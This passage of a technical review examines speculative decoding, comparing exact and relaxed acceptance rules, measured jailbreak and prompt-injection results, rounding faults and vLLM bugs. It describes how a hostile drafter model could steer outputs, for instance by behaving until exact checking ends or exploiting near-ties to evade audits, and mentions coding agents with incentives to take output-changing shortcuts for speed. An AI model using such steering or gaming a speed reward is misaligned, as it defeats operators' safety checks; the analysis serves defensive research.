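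The target's probabilities therefore don't constrain the tokens the judge approves, so the protection depends on the judge. Judge Decoding trains the judge on examples that people have selected. AutoJudge generates its own labels by inserting the drafter's token, letting the target finish the response and checking whether the final answer stays the same. If it does, AutoJudge labels the disagreement unimportant. This test is sensible for a math problem, but a change that leaves the final answer correct and introduces a hidden flaw elsewhere would also count as unimportant, and a hostile drafter would propose such changes.

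### What fewer rejections cost

Yin and colleagues prove that relaxation has a fixed minimum price. Consider any rule that accepts each token at least as often as the exact rule does and uses the best possible recovery distribution. At a single position,

rejection rate + total variation distance of the output from p = total variation distance between p and q.

The total variation distance between p and q is the total probability the drafter gives tokens in excess of their target probability. The system either rejects this excess or lets it into the output. A good recovery distribution adds nothing to tokens that already have their full target probability, so the output's distance from p equals the excess let through. Reducing the rejection rate by ten percentage points therefore adds at least 0.10 to the distance.

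In the example, the total is 0.75. The table shows how each rule divides this total and the factor by which it changes the probability of two of the tokens.

| Rule | Output | Rejection rate | Distance from p | Ratio for "comply" | Ratio for "other" | Cap on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (0.85, 0.12, 0.03) | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lenience, l = 0.5 | (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 2 | 2 | 1/l, if q is honest |
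| Additive allowance, e = 0.1 | (0.68, 0.22, 0.10) | 0.58 | 0.17 | 1.8 | 3.3 | None |
| Equal mixture | (0.475, 0.46, 0.065) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 3.8 | 2.2 | None |
| Judge that approves "comply" | (0.17, 0.80, 0.03) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 6.7 | 1 | None |
| SpecCascade, fraction 0.1 | (0.185, 0.812, 0.003) | 0.10 | 0.69 | 6.8 | 0.1 | One over the threshold |
| Typical acceptance, redrawing from q | (0.11, 0.89, 0) | 0.10 | 0.77 | 7.4 | 0 | One over the threshold |

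The last two rules have totals of about 0.79 and 0.87, both above the minimum. The theorem doesn't cover them because they accept "other" less often than the exact rule does. Typical acceptance's recovery rule also raises its total, because redrawing from the drafter mostly produces more of the token that the drafter already proposes too often.

The theorem gives no basis for choosing among the rules that attain its minimum. Wang and colleagues prove that every fixed mixture is one of these rules, with a rejection rate of w times the distance between p and q. They report that their learned weights beat the trade-off between speed and answer quality, but a learned mixture still obeys the equation at each position.

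For safety, the important difference between the rules is which tokens receive the extra probability. In the table, lenience and the additive allowance have almost the same rejection rate and distance, but the allowance raises the probability of the least likely token much more.

### Is exact matching too strict?

Designers of relaxed rules argue that users don't need the target's exact distribution. *Cactus* (Hao and Mou, 2026) calls exact matching "unnecessarily restrictive", since operators already change that distribution through top-k sampling and temperature. Exact rules also reject correct tokens merely because the drafter gave them a higher probability than the target did.

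Narasimhan and colleagues question whether the target is the right standard. The small model is better than the large one on some inputs, so a good combination can beat both. They prove a bound on how far one of their rules falls short of the best possible choice between the two models. But the bound grows with the distance of both the drafter and the target from the true distribution of text, so it guarantees little if the drafter is hostile.

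Hao and Mou accept that the deviation needs a limit, and their method, Cactus, sets one using KL divergence. This measure is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between a new distribution and the target, weighted by the new distribution. For each drafted token, Cactus raises that token's target probability as far as a divergence budget d allows and shrinks the others in proportion. An approximate solution gives the raised probability as

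p(x) + √(2d × p(x) × (1 − p(x))),

with a maximum of 1. The system then runs the exact test and draws any replacement as if this adjusted distribution were the target.

The budget applies separately to the adjusted distribution for each possible draft. Hao and Mou also prove that the divergence of the overall output has an upper bound that shrinks to zero as d does. They have no formula for this bound, so operators must tune d by experiment. They attribute the distortion in typical acceptance to its implicit use of cross-entropy, which is KL divergence plus the entropy of the new distribution. Putting all the probability on one token removes the entropy term, so using cross-entropy can permit a much larger divergence from the target.

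Cactus's budget is large at the settings in the paper's main experiments, 0.75 and 1. With d = 1, the refusal example gives (0.32, 0.58, 0.10), so the system complies more often than it refuses. The ratio of a token's output probability to its target probability also has no constant cap, because it can reach 1 + √(2d(1 − p(x))/p(x)). At d = 1, a token with a target probability of one in a million can become about 1,400 times as likely, or roughly one in 700. This change would use less than one percent of the budget, because KL divergence is an average and a large change to a very rare token barely affects it.

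In the example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 gives (0.64, 0.24, 0.12). Compared with a lenience of 0.5, this makes complying equally likely and "other" twice as likely. An operator who would accept that temperature has little reason to object to the size of the change that lenience makes.

But temperature and top-k settings depend only on the target, so the operator can test their effects before deployment and no drafter can alter them. Under a relaxed rule, the drafter's probabilities help determine which tokens become more likely. If those probabilities were (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the same lenience would double the probability of "other" and leave that of "comply" almost unchanged. The defenders' argument therefore works best for rules with a low ratio cap that holds even if the drafter is dishonest, because the operator can then judge whether an increase of that size would be tolerable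 for any token. The increase must also be tolerable at every position, since these caps apply to single tokens and multiply over a text. For mixtures, additive allowances and judges, the operator cannot derive such a cap from the target's probabilities alone.

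## Measured effects on answer quality and safety

The formulas give each rule's output distribution but not how much worse the answers become, which depends on how often the drafter and target disagree and how much those disagreements matter. Four 2026 studies measured this on real models. Together they indicate that under greedy decoding, an exact rule stops a badly behaved drafter from affecting the output, apart from rounding. Relaxed rules allow some of the drafter's weaknesses into the output, more on safety tests than on usefulness tests, and often save less time than their acceptance rates suggest.

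### A badly behaved drafter under an exact rule

In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama drafter to prefer the more harmful of two answers. The training data were 12,800 pairs of answers with the less harmful one labeled as preferred, and Kadadekar reversed the labels before training. Running alone, the original model refused 93 percent of the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark, while the retrained model refused 2 percent.

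Each version then drafted for the same 3-billion-parameter target with greedy decoding. The two sets of outputs were identical to the byte across 4,006 samples, which came from only 953 different prompts, each run under several settings. The refusal rate on AdvBench was 79 percent with either drafter, the same as for the target alone. The proof implies both results for greedy decoding, so the experiment mainly checks that vLLM's code works correctly, at least on these prompts.

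Across three pairs of models with ordinary drafters, 2,592 of 2,859 outputs (90.66 percent) matched what the target wrote alone. Kadadekar attributes the 267 mismatches to rounding. Ten of them, or 0.35 percent of all comparisons, changed the safety classification of the answer.

The study also reports no safety effect under "typical acceptance", but the term probably doesn't refer here to Medusa's relaxed rule, for which that result would be surprising. Kadadekar selected it by changing a vLLM option from "strict" to "probabilistic", and vLLM's documentation describes its sampler as one that "strictly follows" Leviathan and colleagues' algorithm. In *Wire draft_probs into probabilistic draft_model rejection*, a proposed correction to vLLM, the programmer bedeks (2026) reports that one older part of the code ran the "probabilistic" option without the drafter's probabilities and used a fallback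 rule instead. In *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found no relaxed rule in vLLM 0.26.0, a later version than Kadadekar's 0.19, and had to add their own. The study is therefore best read as a test of exact rules only.

A single comparison in the study could also reliably detect only changes of at least about seven or eight percentage points in a safety score. Kadadekar did not test sampling above temperature zero, where a drafter can influence the text more.

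### Safety falls before usefulness

Relaxed rules change safety, even with greedy decoding. In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six such rules at a range of settings. They used two pairs of small models, Qwen3 with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and Llama with 1 and 8 billion.

Two of the tests measured security. One used 200 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The other used 200 prompt injections, which place hostile instructions in text the model is processing. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Two more tests measured usefulness, one with the HumanEval programming problems and the other with 200 grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

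The study reports how much of the target's advantage over the drafter each system kept, where 0 is the drafter's score and 1 is the target's. The relaxed rules kept an average of 0.744 on the security tests and 0.905 on the usefulness tests for Qwen, and 0.719 and 0.866 for Llama. The table converts the results back to the percentage of attacks resisted or problems solved.

| Test | Drafter alone | Target alone | Exact rule | Relaxed rules, average |
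|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, jailbreaks | 19.5 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen, prompt injections | 3.0 | 82.0 | 75.3 | 58.3 |
| Qwen, HumanEval | 39.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 90.1 |
| Llama, jailbreaks | 10.5 | 91.5 | 84.1 | 65.7 |
| Llama, prompt injections | 6.0 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 64.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 42.7 | 70.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 41.0 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 78.5 |

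For Llama, jailbreaks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against the target model alone and an average of 34.3 percent of the time under the relaxed rules. The math score fell by only 3.5 points.

The column for the exact rule shows how noisy these numbers are. With greedy decoding, an exact rule should keep all of the target's advantage, for a value of 1, but the measured values ranged from 0.909 to 1.019. The lowest value, for Llama on jailbreaks, is a shortfall of about 15 of the 200 prompts. Kadadekar saw a much smaller shift from rounding, so the automated judge or the implementation may also have added noise.

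Some results for individual relaxed rules fall within this range and show no clear harm. The MARS rule, for example, kept 0.993 on jailbreaks with Qwen. But the averages fall well outside the range. With the exact rule as the baseline instead of the target alone, the loss from relaxation was about 0.23 on the security tests for both families, compared with 0.07 on the usefulness tests for Qwen and 0.09 for Llama.

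Security also often declined before usefulness as Zhang and colleagues loosened the rules for accepting drafted tokens. It often began to fall once the system accepted about 30 percent of them, while usefulness held up until about 70 percent under several rules. An operator who loosened a rule until the math and coding scores dropped would therefore have weakened the model's defenses well before that point.

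Relaxation also saved little time on the usefulness tests. For Qwen, it raised the average speedup from 1.73 to 1.79 times on the two usefulness tests, and from 1.05 to 1.49 times on the two security tests. This is likely because the drafter's tokens already match the target's on most of a math solution, but the drafter tends to comply with attacks that the target would refuse. If so, much of the extra speed on the security tests comes from accepting tokens that the target would have replaced with a refusal.

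The six rules differ in which tokens they accept. MARS accepts only the target's first choice, or its second choice when the two have similar logits, and it kept the most on both security tests with both families. SpecCascade kept only 0.566 on jailbreaks with Qwen. None of the six rules fits the earlier definition of lenience. The study attributes its first rule to Leviathan and colleagues, but the formula adds a constant to p(x)/q(x) instead of dividing by a lenience factor. Every drafted token therefore has at least that constant chance of being accepted, however low its probability under the target, so the rule has no ratio cap.

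### Why the first tokens matter most

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference between security and usefulness with a bound on how far a relaxed rule can move any test score between 0 and 1. It combines two quantities at each position t:

- d_t is the total variation distance between the system's next-token distribution and the target's.
- s_t is the sensitivity, the largest difference that the choice of this token can make to the expected final score, if the target writes everything after it.

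The average score changes by at most the sum of d_t × s_t over all positions, with each product averaged over the prefixes that the relaxed rule produces.

The proof compares a series of systems. The first uses the exact rule throughout, the second uses the relaxed rule for the first token only, the third for the first two tokens, and so on until the last uses it for every token. Neighboring systems differ at a single position t. At worst, a probability of d_t moves from the best token to the worst at that position, which changes the expected score by d_t × s_t. Adding up these changes over all positions gives the bound.

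In the earlier refusal example, a lenience of 0.5 changed the probabilities of refusing, complying and doing something else from (0.85, 0.12, 0.03) to (0.70, 0.24, 0.06), a distance of 0.15. Suppose that answers starting with a refusal are always safe, answers starting with compliance are never safe, and the rest are safe half the time. The average safety score then falls from 0.865 to 0.73, a drop of 0.135, which is within the bound of 0.15 × 1. Late in a refusal, where no token changes the expected score by more than 0.01, the same distance could lower the score by at most 0.0015.

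Zhang and colleagues estimated the sensitivity by trying the target's most likely tokens at a sample of positions, because an exact calculation would require trying every token in the vocabulary. For each token tried, they had the target finish the answer several times, then compared the average scores. On the security tests, the sensitivity and the distance d_t were both highest in the first few tokens. In math and programming, the sensitivity was spread more evenly, since a mistake anywhere can make the answer wrong.

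This estimate leaves out tokens to which the target assigns low probability, which are the ones a hostile drafter might insert. The bound covers them, but it is loose for long texts. With a distance of 0.01 and a sensitivity of 0.2 at each of 1,000 positions, the sum is 2, which is uninformative for a score that can't change by more than 1.

### Checking the opening more strictly

If most of the harm comes from the first few tokens, the system can check those exactly and check the rest less strictly. Zhang and colleagues propose SecureSD, a method based on this idea. By default, it applies the exact rule to the first L tokens of each answer and any chosen relaxed rule to the rest. They also tried a gradual transition, which protected the model about as well but ran more slowly.

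On jailbreaks, checking a single token exactly raised the retained share of the target's advantage by an average of 0.27 for Qwen but only 0.04 for Llama. Checking four tokens raised it by 0.32 for Llama. On prompt injections, checking four tokens raised it by 0.21 for Qwen and 0.14 for Llama. Scores on the usefulness tests barely changed, and checking four tokens lowered the average speedup by less than 0.03 on every test.

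The right number of tokens depends on the models, and too few can leave much of the harm in place. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama target, SecureSD raised the retained share from 0.512 to 0.956 on prompt injections, but only from 0.571 to 0.690 on jailbreaks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against models that use tools, it raised the average from 0.696 to 0.808 for the smaller Qwen pair. The gains persisted without greedy decoding. For Qwen on jailbreaks, they stayed between 0.24 and 0.27 at temperatures from 0 to 1.

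An attacker could respond by aiming for a later part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested 200 prompt injections adapted in this way, with the first 12 tokens checked exactly. SecureSD raised the share of attacks that the Qwen system resisted from 41.5 to 60.5 percent, close to the 62.5 percent for the target model alone. The researchers suggest that once an answer starts as the target would start it, the drafter's predictions differ from the target's more often, so even the relaxed rule accepts fewer of the drafter's tokens.

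That explanation relies on the drafter being ordinary. A hostile drafter that knew L could propose sensible tokens until the strict checking ended and only then try to change the answer. After that point, SecureSD would give no more protection than the relaxed rule. The tokens that determine whether a long program is safe may also come near its end.

### A fair baseline for answer quality

Earlier papers often reported that relaxed rules barely reduced answer quality on ordinary tasks. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* traces part of this to an unfair comparison. SpecCascade removes tokens whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the top token's, but earlier papers compared it with a target that had no such cutoff. Removing unlikely tokens can improve accuracy on its own, so the benefit of the cutoff hid the damage done by the relaxed rule. An operator can instead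 apply the same cutoff to the target itself, which is known as min-p sampling, and keep an exact checking rule.

The table shows the effect with EAGLE-3, the newest EAGLE drafter in the study, attached to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over several settings. The tests cover competition math (MATH), programming (MBPP+), knowledge questions in many languages (INCLUDE) and software tool calls (BFCL). Each relaxed rule is listed next to an exact rule with the same kind of cutoff.

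| Test | Exact, no cutoff | Exact, SpecCascade's cutoff | SpecCascade | Exact, typical acceptance's cutoff | Typical acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73.2 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 69.8 |
| MBPP+ | 59.3 | 61.8 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 56.9 |
| INCLUDE | 35.5 | 37.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 27.9 |
| BFCL | 86.0 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 86.3 | 81.4 |

On MATH, SpecCascade appears to improve the target model's score by three points, but it does slightly worse than the exact rule with the same cutoff. Typical acceptance scores about five to nine points below its fair baseline.

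Quality losses are more visible on harder problems. SpecCascade scored 0.38 percentage points below its fair baseline on GSM8K and 6.67 points below it on AIME, a difficult high-school math competition. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap there amounts to two problems and is less reliable than it looks.

The evidence is also weaker without EAGLE-3. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen target and a separate half-billion-parameter drafter, SpecCascade's average scores are about one point below the fair baseline on MATH and INCLUDE, match it on MBPP+ and are slightly above it on BFCL. The proof about trees of top choices predicts larger gaps under EAGLE-3, but the two experiments also used different targets, so comparing them doesn't isolate EAGLE-3's effect.

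The same study's experiments support a ratio cap, which limits how far the drafter can raise any one token's probability. On MBPP+, the exact rule solved 75.7 percent of the problems. Variants of lenience and mixture rules solved between 50 and 66 percent without the cap and between 75 and 76 percent with it. The cap therefore protected quality, but it removed most of the extra speed, since the capped variants accepted only slightly more tokens per round than the exact rule.

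Rules with a trained judge were less predictable. On MBPP+, a programming test, a judge trained mostly on math problems averaged 76.7 percent, while one trained mostly on programming averaged only 57.9 percent. The programming-trained judge also approved many more drafts, so part of its lower score comes from looser checking.

Two of the errors show that changing one or two characters can be harmful. In one programming task, the two versions of a function differed only in the final return value, which was 0 with SpecCascade and, correctly, n with the exact rule. In a tool call, SpecCascade produced "x^2" where the tool required "x**2", an error that occurred 14 times across the study's runs. Checking the first few tokens exactly would probably not prevent errors like these.

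### Accepting more tokens without finishing sooner

The usual measures of speed, tokens per round and tokens per second, don't account for changes in the length of the answer. An exact rule guarantees that the average length stays the same, but a relaxed rule doesn't. If a relaxed rule raises the number of tokens per target pass from 3 to 4 but makes the answer 1.5 times as long, the system needs 1.5 × 3/4 = 1.125 times as many passes and finishes later.

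Wang and colleagues tested five relaxed rules with twelve pairs of targets and drafters on six sets of tasks, a total of 360 combinations, sampling at temperature 1. At each rule's loosest setting, the systems accepted an average of 1.34 times as many draft tokens per round as with the exact rule, but the answers were 1.54 times as long. In 114 of the 360 combinations, the relaxed rule needed more target passes than the exact one.

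A few extreme cases raise these averages. With one Llama model and an EAGLE drafter, Cactus made answers 4 to 13 times as long. The median answer grew by only 8 percent, and the median number of passes fell by 7 percent, so the typical combination still saved a little time. But accuracy dropped by at least two points in 198 of the 300 combinations with objective grading.

The table gives each rule's average at its loosest setting, relative to the exact rule. The study's simplified form of "mentored decoding" has the same formula as lenience, with l = 0.25 at this setting.

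| Rule | Length of answers | Target passes | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus | 2.51 times | 1.31 times | 19 |
| Fuzzy speculative decoding | 1.46 times | 1.31 times | 21 |
| Cascade rule that picks one model's whole distribution | 1.55 times | 1.01 times | 14 |
| Lenience | 1.21 times | 0.98 times | 3 |
| SpecCascade, token-specific rule | 0.96 times | 0.86 times | 0.5 |

Lenience saved almost no passes, even with a setting that lets a token become four times as likely. SpecCascade did best. This version can also reject tokens that the exact rule would accept, and the extra tokens it accepted were usually the target's first or second choice. However, SpecCascade did poorly on jailbreaks in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The two studies may have used different variants and settings, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to infer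 safety from math and programming scores.

The longer answers seem to come from unlikely tokens. Wang and colleagues recorded the target's probability for each drafted token in a sample of runs. Tokens that only the relaxed rule accepted had a median probability between 0.01 and 0.09 for every relaxed rule except SpecCascade. Tokens that the exact rule also accepted had a median of at least 0.78. Raising the temperature under the exact rule also makes unlikely tokens more common, and raising it from 1 to 1.2 made one model's GSM8K answers 27% longer. In models that write out their reasoning before answering, most of the extra text was in the reasoning. Wang and colleagues do not explain why an unlikely token makes a model reason for longer.

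Some of the lost accuracy comes from answers that never finished. Among 1,132 runs that were still reasoning near the length limit, forcing the model to stop and answer raised the number of correct answers from 126 to 439. A higher limit might also have recovered some of these answers, but it would have taken more time.

The results also depend heavily on the drafter. When a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model drafted for an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, relaxed rules cut the target passes by 29 percent on average and lowered accuracy in only 4 of 25 graded combinations. Relaxation therefore harms accuracy least when the drafter resembles the target, and an operator can't assume that an untrusted drafter does.

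### The missing test of a steering drafter

None of the four studies tests a capable drafter that tries to steer the output under sampling. Kadadekar's drafter had harmful preferences, but greedy decoding with an exact rule kept them from affecting the output. The other three studies used relaxed rules with ordinary drafters, and the harm they measured comes from a weak model's mistakes. These drafters were either separate models with at most 1.7 billion parameters or small modules attached to the target.

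A hostile drafter could do more damage with fewer changes. It could match the target closely on most of the text, which would keep acceptance rates and benchmark scores high, and try to change only the tokens that decide the outcome. It could also stay harmless on most prompts. If it acted on one prompt in a thousand, a 200-prompt test would have only an 18 percent chance of including at least one such prompt.

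A direct test would be to train a drafter against a particular relaxed rule, rewarding it for both acceptance and a chosen harmful outcome, and then measure that outcome at ordinary temperatures. Until someone runs such a test, average scores from ordinary drafters can show that a relaxed rule is unsafe, but they can't show that it is safe with an untrusted drafter.

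## Where real systems depart from the proof: arithmetic and software faults

The proofs assume exact arithmetic and correct code. In practice, rounding makes the verifier's probabilities depend slightly on how many tokens it checks at once, and a bug can make the code apply a different rule from the intended one.

### Why checking five tokens differs from generating one

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

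Every logit comes from many long sums. A graphics processor splits each sum into parts, adds up the parts in parallel and then combines the results. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the split depends on the size of the input, because different splits are fastest for different sizes. The processor can therefore add the same numbers in a different order when it checks five tokens in one pass than when it generates one token. Processing several users' requests together, as most servers do, can also change the order.

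Chordiya measured this on a laptop without running a drafter. Scoring the last five tokens of a text together instead of one at a time moved some logits by up to about 0.1. If every logit moves by at most 0.1, each token's probability changes by at most a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22. Under sampling, rounding therefore resembles a relaxed rule with a low ratio cap. Under greedy decoding, rounding changes the text only when it changes which token ranks first, and the change is then abrupt.

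### From a near-tie to a different text

*Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) gives an example from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model running in bfloat16, a common number format with only eight significant binary digits. In this format, logits between 16 and 32 must be multiples of 0.125. When the model generated one token at a time, one answer contained the words "Two-thirds of the remainder are to her", and the logit of "her" was 0.25, or two steps, above that of the next candidate. When the model checked four drafted tokens per pass, this lead disappeared and the system chose "family" instead. The first 95 tokens of the two answers were identical, but every token after "her" or "family" was generated from a different prefix.

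Khan and Kumar R found that checking four drafts per pass changed 90 of 150 answers, each up to 128 tokens long. When they reran 60 of the answers with the one-token procedure, none changed. The share of answers that had changed rose from 32 percent by token 64 to 60 percent by token 128. Running four requests together without a drafter changed 69 percent of answers, so speculation wasn't unusually disruptive.

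In *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026) confirmed the cause by changing only the number format. They compared greedy outputs with and without drafting on 1,190 prompts, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a built-in drafter. The outputs matched exactly for 45 percent of prompts in bfloat16, 87 percent in a 16-bit format with more significant digits, and 100 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. The bfloat16 rate also varied by task, from 11 percent for English poetry to 88 percent for correcting English grammar, probably because a poem has many more places where two words are almost equally likely. This variation helps explain why Kadadekar's match rate of 90.66 percent was so much higher.

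A different text isn't necessarily less accurate. Khan and Kumar R compared both procedures' token choices with those of a 32-bit copy of the model at 5,380 positions. One-token decoding differed from the copy at 34 positions, and checking several drafts differed at 24.

### How much influence rounding gives the drafter

The number of drafted tokens affects the rounding, so a drafter that chooses this number has a small influence the theorem doesn't cover. On Khan and Kumar R's hardware, passes over two and three tokens gave identical logits, as did passes over four, five and six. But the results of two-token and five-token passes matched at only 76.5 percent of positions. A drafter that could predict the rounding might settle a near-tie by proposing one token instead of four, which shortens the pass from five tokens to two. Someone who sends other requests to the same server might do the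 same by changing the batch size.

This influence is limited to tokens with nearly equal logits under the target model. Every first difference that Khan and Kumar R found, including those from batching, occurred where the top two logits were at most 0.375 apart, while the median gap over all positions was 3.12. Checking four drafts changed the top choice at 37 of 5,253 positions (about 0.7%). A drafter that can choose among several lengths might have somewhat more influence, but still only over such near-ties.

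Tokens with nearly equal scores can still differ in meaning. Khan and Kumar R examined 52 multiple-choice cases where the text changed and both versions stated an answer, and the answer was the same in all of them. But a few of Kadadekar's mismatches changed the answer's safety classification, and a target model that gives refusing and complying nearly equal probability could be pushed either way. None of these studies tested a drafter that chooses draft lengths to influence the output, so the size of that effect is unknown.

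Drafter invariance lets the operator audit a text by regenerating it without the drafter and looking for mismatches. Rounding also weakens this audit, because a mismatch is little evidence of tampering if most untampered outputs contain one. The operator must also check whether the mismatched tokens were nearly tied, or make the arithmetic reproducible.

### Making the arithmetic reproducible

Khan and Kumar R tried rechecking near-ties with a one-token pass on 100 prompts, and it barely helped. The one-token pass read from the model's cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, and the multi-token passes had already written slightly different numbers into that cache.

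| Procedure | Answers that differ from one-token decoding | Target passes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Checking up to four drafts | 61 of 100 | 0.75 |
| The same, rechecking near-ties with the existing cache | 58 of 100 | 0.86 |
| The same, rebuilding the cache before each recheck | 0 of 100 | 7.24 |
| Every pass covers five positions, with drafts | 66 of 100 | 0.75 |

Rebuilding the cache works, but it takes far more passes than not speculating. Lowering the largest gap treated as a near-tie from 0.375 to 0.125 still left no differences but took 3.55 passes per token. In the last row, every pass covered exactly five positions, with filler tokens in the unused ones, and the text was the same with and without drafts on all 100 prompts. This method requires the operator to accept five-position decoding as the reference, but it stops the drafter from affecting the rounding through the draft length.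 Khan and Kumar R ran one request at a time, so a busy server would also have to control for the batch size.

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. A batch-invariant kernel always adds numbers in the same order, however many tokens or requests it handles. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang both offer batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues found that one such kernel multiplied matrices 63 percent more slowly than the standard version. In their test of a whole server, 11 ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed reproducible output, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415 tokens per second.

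Their alternative, LLM-42, borrows the structure of speculative decoding. The server generates tokens the fast way, then replays them through the same model in windows of a fixed size, which fixes the order of the additions. It releases the tokens that match. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back to the last one that did. More than half of the requests never had to go back, and requests that don't need reproducible output can skip the check. The replay should also remove an untrusted drafter's influence on the rounding, because it computes every released token in a way the drafter can't alter, though Gond and colleagues didn't design it for that purpose.

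### What vLLM promises, and two faults in its code

vLLM's documentation page *Speculative Decoding* describes the method as lossless "up to the precision limits of hardware numerics". It cites tests that compare samples from the checking code with the target distribution, and others that compare greedy outputs with and without a drafter. vLLM doesn't guarantee the same token probabilities for a request in every run, and the page warns that rounding and changes in batch size can alter the text.

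Software faults have also made the code depart from the intended rule. In April 2025, WoosukKwon (2025), in *[V1][Spec Decode] Always use argmax for sampling draft tokens* reported that vLLM's main version drew draft tokens at random but ignored their probabilities in the acceptance test, which must use the same q that produced the draft. To use these probabilities, vLLM would have to store them until a later step, because it checks the drafts before it generates the next ones. That step may come much later if the server pauses the request. WoosukKwon avoided the problem by making the drafter always propose its top choice.

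Whether the fault changed the output distribution depends on what the test used instead of q. WoosukKwon's discussion reports no wrong outputs. If the test treated each draft as certain, as it did after the repair, it applied the point-mass rule, which is exact however the drafter picks its tokens, and the fault only wasted time. The test would have become inexact with one further small mistake, if the code accepted x with probability p(x) but did not remove x before drawing a replacement. In the running example, with target probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and drafter probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, that mistake would give output probabilities of 0.44, 0.384 and 0.176.

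The repair reduced the number of tokens produced per round. At a temperature of 0.7, an EAGLE-3 drafter produced 2.89 when it always proposed its top choice, compared with 3.25 when it sampled. WoosukKwon called the loss unacceptable in the long run and the change a "band-aid". In July 2025, andylolu2 (2025) proposed storing the probabilities with each request so that drafters could sample again.

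In 2026, bedeks found a related fault in vLLM, part of which never passed the drafter's probabilities to the test meant to use them. Supplying them raised the acceptance rate from about 22 to 45 percent. Such an increase would be expected if the code had fallen back to the point-mass rule, which in the running example accepts 32 percent of sampled drafts instead of 70. Here too, the reported harm was to speed.

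### Batches that fall out of step

Other faults, which clearly damaged the text, occurred in programs that apply speculative decoding to several texts at once and store them in one rectangular table. If the verifier accepts four draft tokens for one text and one for another, their lengths no longer match, and the program has to realign the rows and update each token's position number, the attention mask and the cache.

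Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding*, tested two published methods, BSP and DSD, that did not preserve the target model's output. Given "The weather today is", the target model continued with "not as bad as it was yesterday", while BSP repeated "not" over and over and DSD produced markers for unknown words. Across three pairs of models, at most 3.5 percent of BSP's outputs and 0.2 percent of DSD's matched ordinary greedy decoding, although the papers introducing both methods had reported competitive speeds.

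BSP's outputs often began correctly and then fell into loops as errors built up in the cache. DSD's outputs usually went wrong almost immediately. DSD also drew the bonus token from the drafter instead of the target. This would be serious with an untrusted drafter, because the drafter could add one unchecked token whenever all the drafts passed.

Zhang and colleagues' repair removes the padding after each round, appends the accepted tokens, pads the rows to equal length again and recalculates the positions. Realignment can take up to 40 percent of the running time, so a second method groups texts that already have the same length. Its throughput with eight texts at once was three times that with a single text. The first version of the paper reports exact agreement with ordinary decoding at about 95 percent, and the latest gives a range of 90.8 to 97.3 percent.

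Rounding could explain the remaining mismatches. With batches of four and no drafter, agreement was about 93 percent for two target models and only 54 percent for the third. vLLM and SGLang store texts of different lengths without padding, so they avoid the alignment problem, but they must still discard the cache entries of rejected drafts correctly.

### Why benchmarks miss these faults

*[V1] [Spec Decode] Support random sampling for spec decode* (LiuXiaoxuanPKU, 2025) added random sampling to vLLM's new checking code. LiuXiaoxuanPKU tested the change partly by comparing GSM8K scores. At temperature 1, the model solved 63 percent of the problems without speculation and 62 percent with it. LiuXiaoxuanPKU noted that scores under sampling were "sometimes better, sometimes worse" and concluded that the code looked correct.

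Such a comparison can't detect a small fault. With 1,000 questions and a true score of 63 percent, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Many different output distributions can also give the same score. Zhang and colleagues warn that ROUGE, which scores a text by the words it shares with a reference, can give even repetitive nonsense a reasonable score.

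Testing the sampler directly is far more sensitive. Chordiya ran the acceptance rule 50,000 times on each of four made-up pairs of distributions, where the correct output probabilities were known. With that many draws, the measured frequency of a token with probability 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.0018, so a fault that raised the probability to 0.21 would stand out. But this tests only the rule itself, so it would miss a fault like the one bedeks found, where the rule never received the right numbers.

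*SpecPilot* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2026) needed a test of the whole system because AI agents were rewriting its code and were rewarded for speed, which gave them a reason to take shortcuts that changed the output. To see whether benchmarks would catch such a change, the paper deliberately added 2 to the logit of every seventh token in the vocabulary, starting after 2,048 tokens of text. This multiplies the odds of an affected token against an unaffected one by about 7.4, but the change in task accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

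Their own test, called token forcing, did catch such faults. It feeds the finished text back through the original system and counts a mismatch wherever a token was not the target's top choice. Even the original system's own text has mismatches on 0.72 percent of tokens, nearly all of them near-ties. The test therefore rejects a new system only if its mismatch rate is over half a percentage point higher, or if it has more mismatches with a large gap between the two tokens. A fault that swapped a few near-tied tokens per thousand could still pass. The test also relies on greedy decoding, because sampling can correctly produce a token that isn't the top choice.

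### Text generated for training

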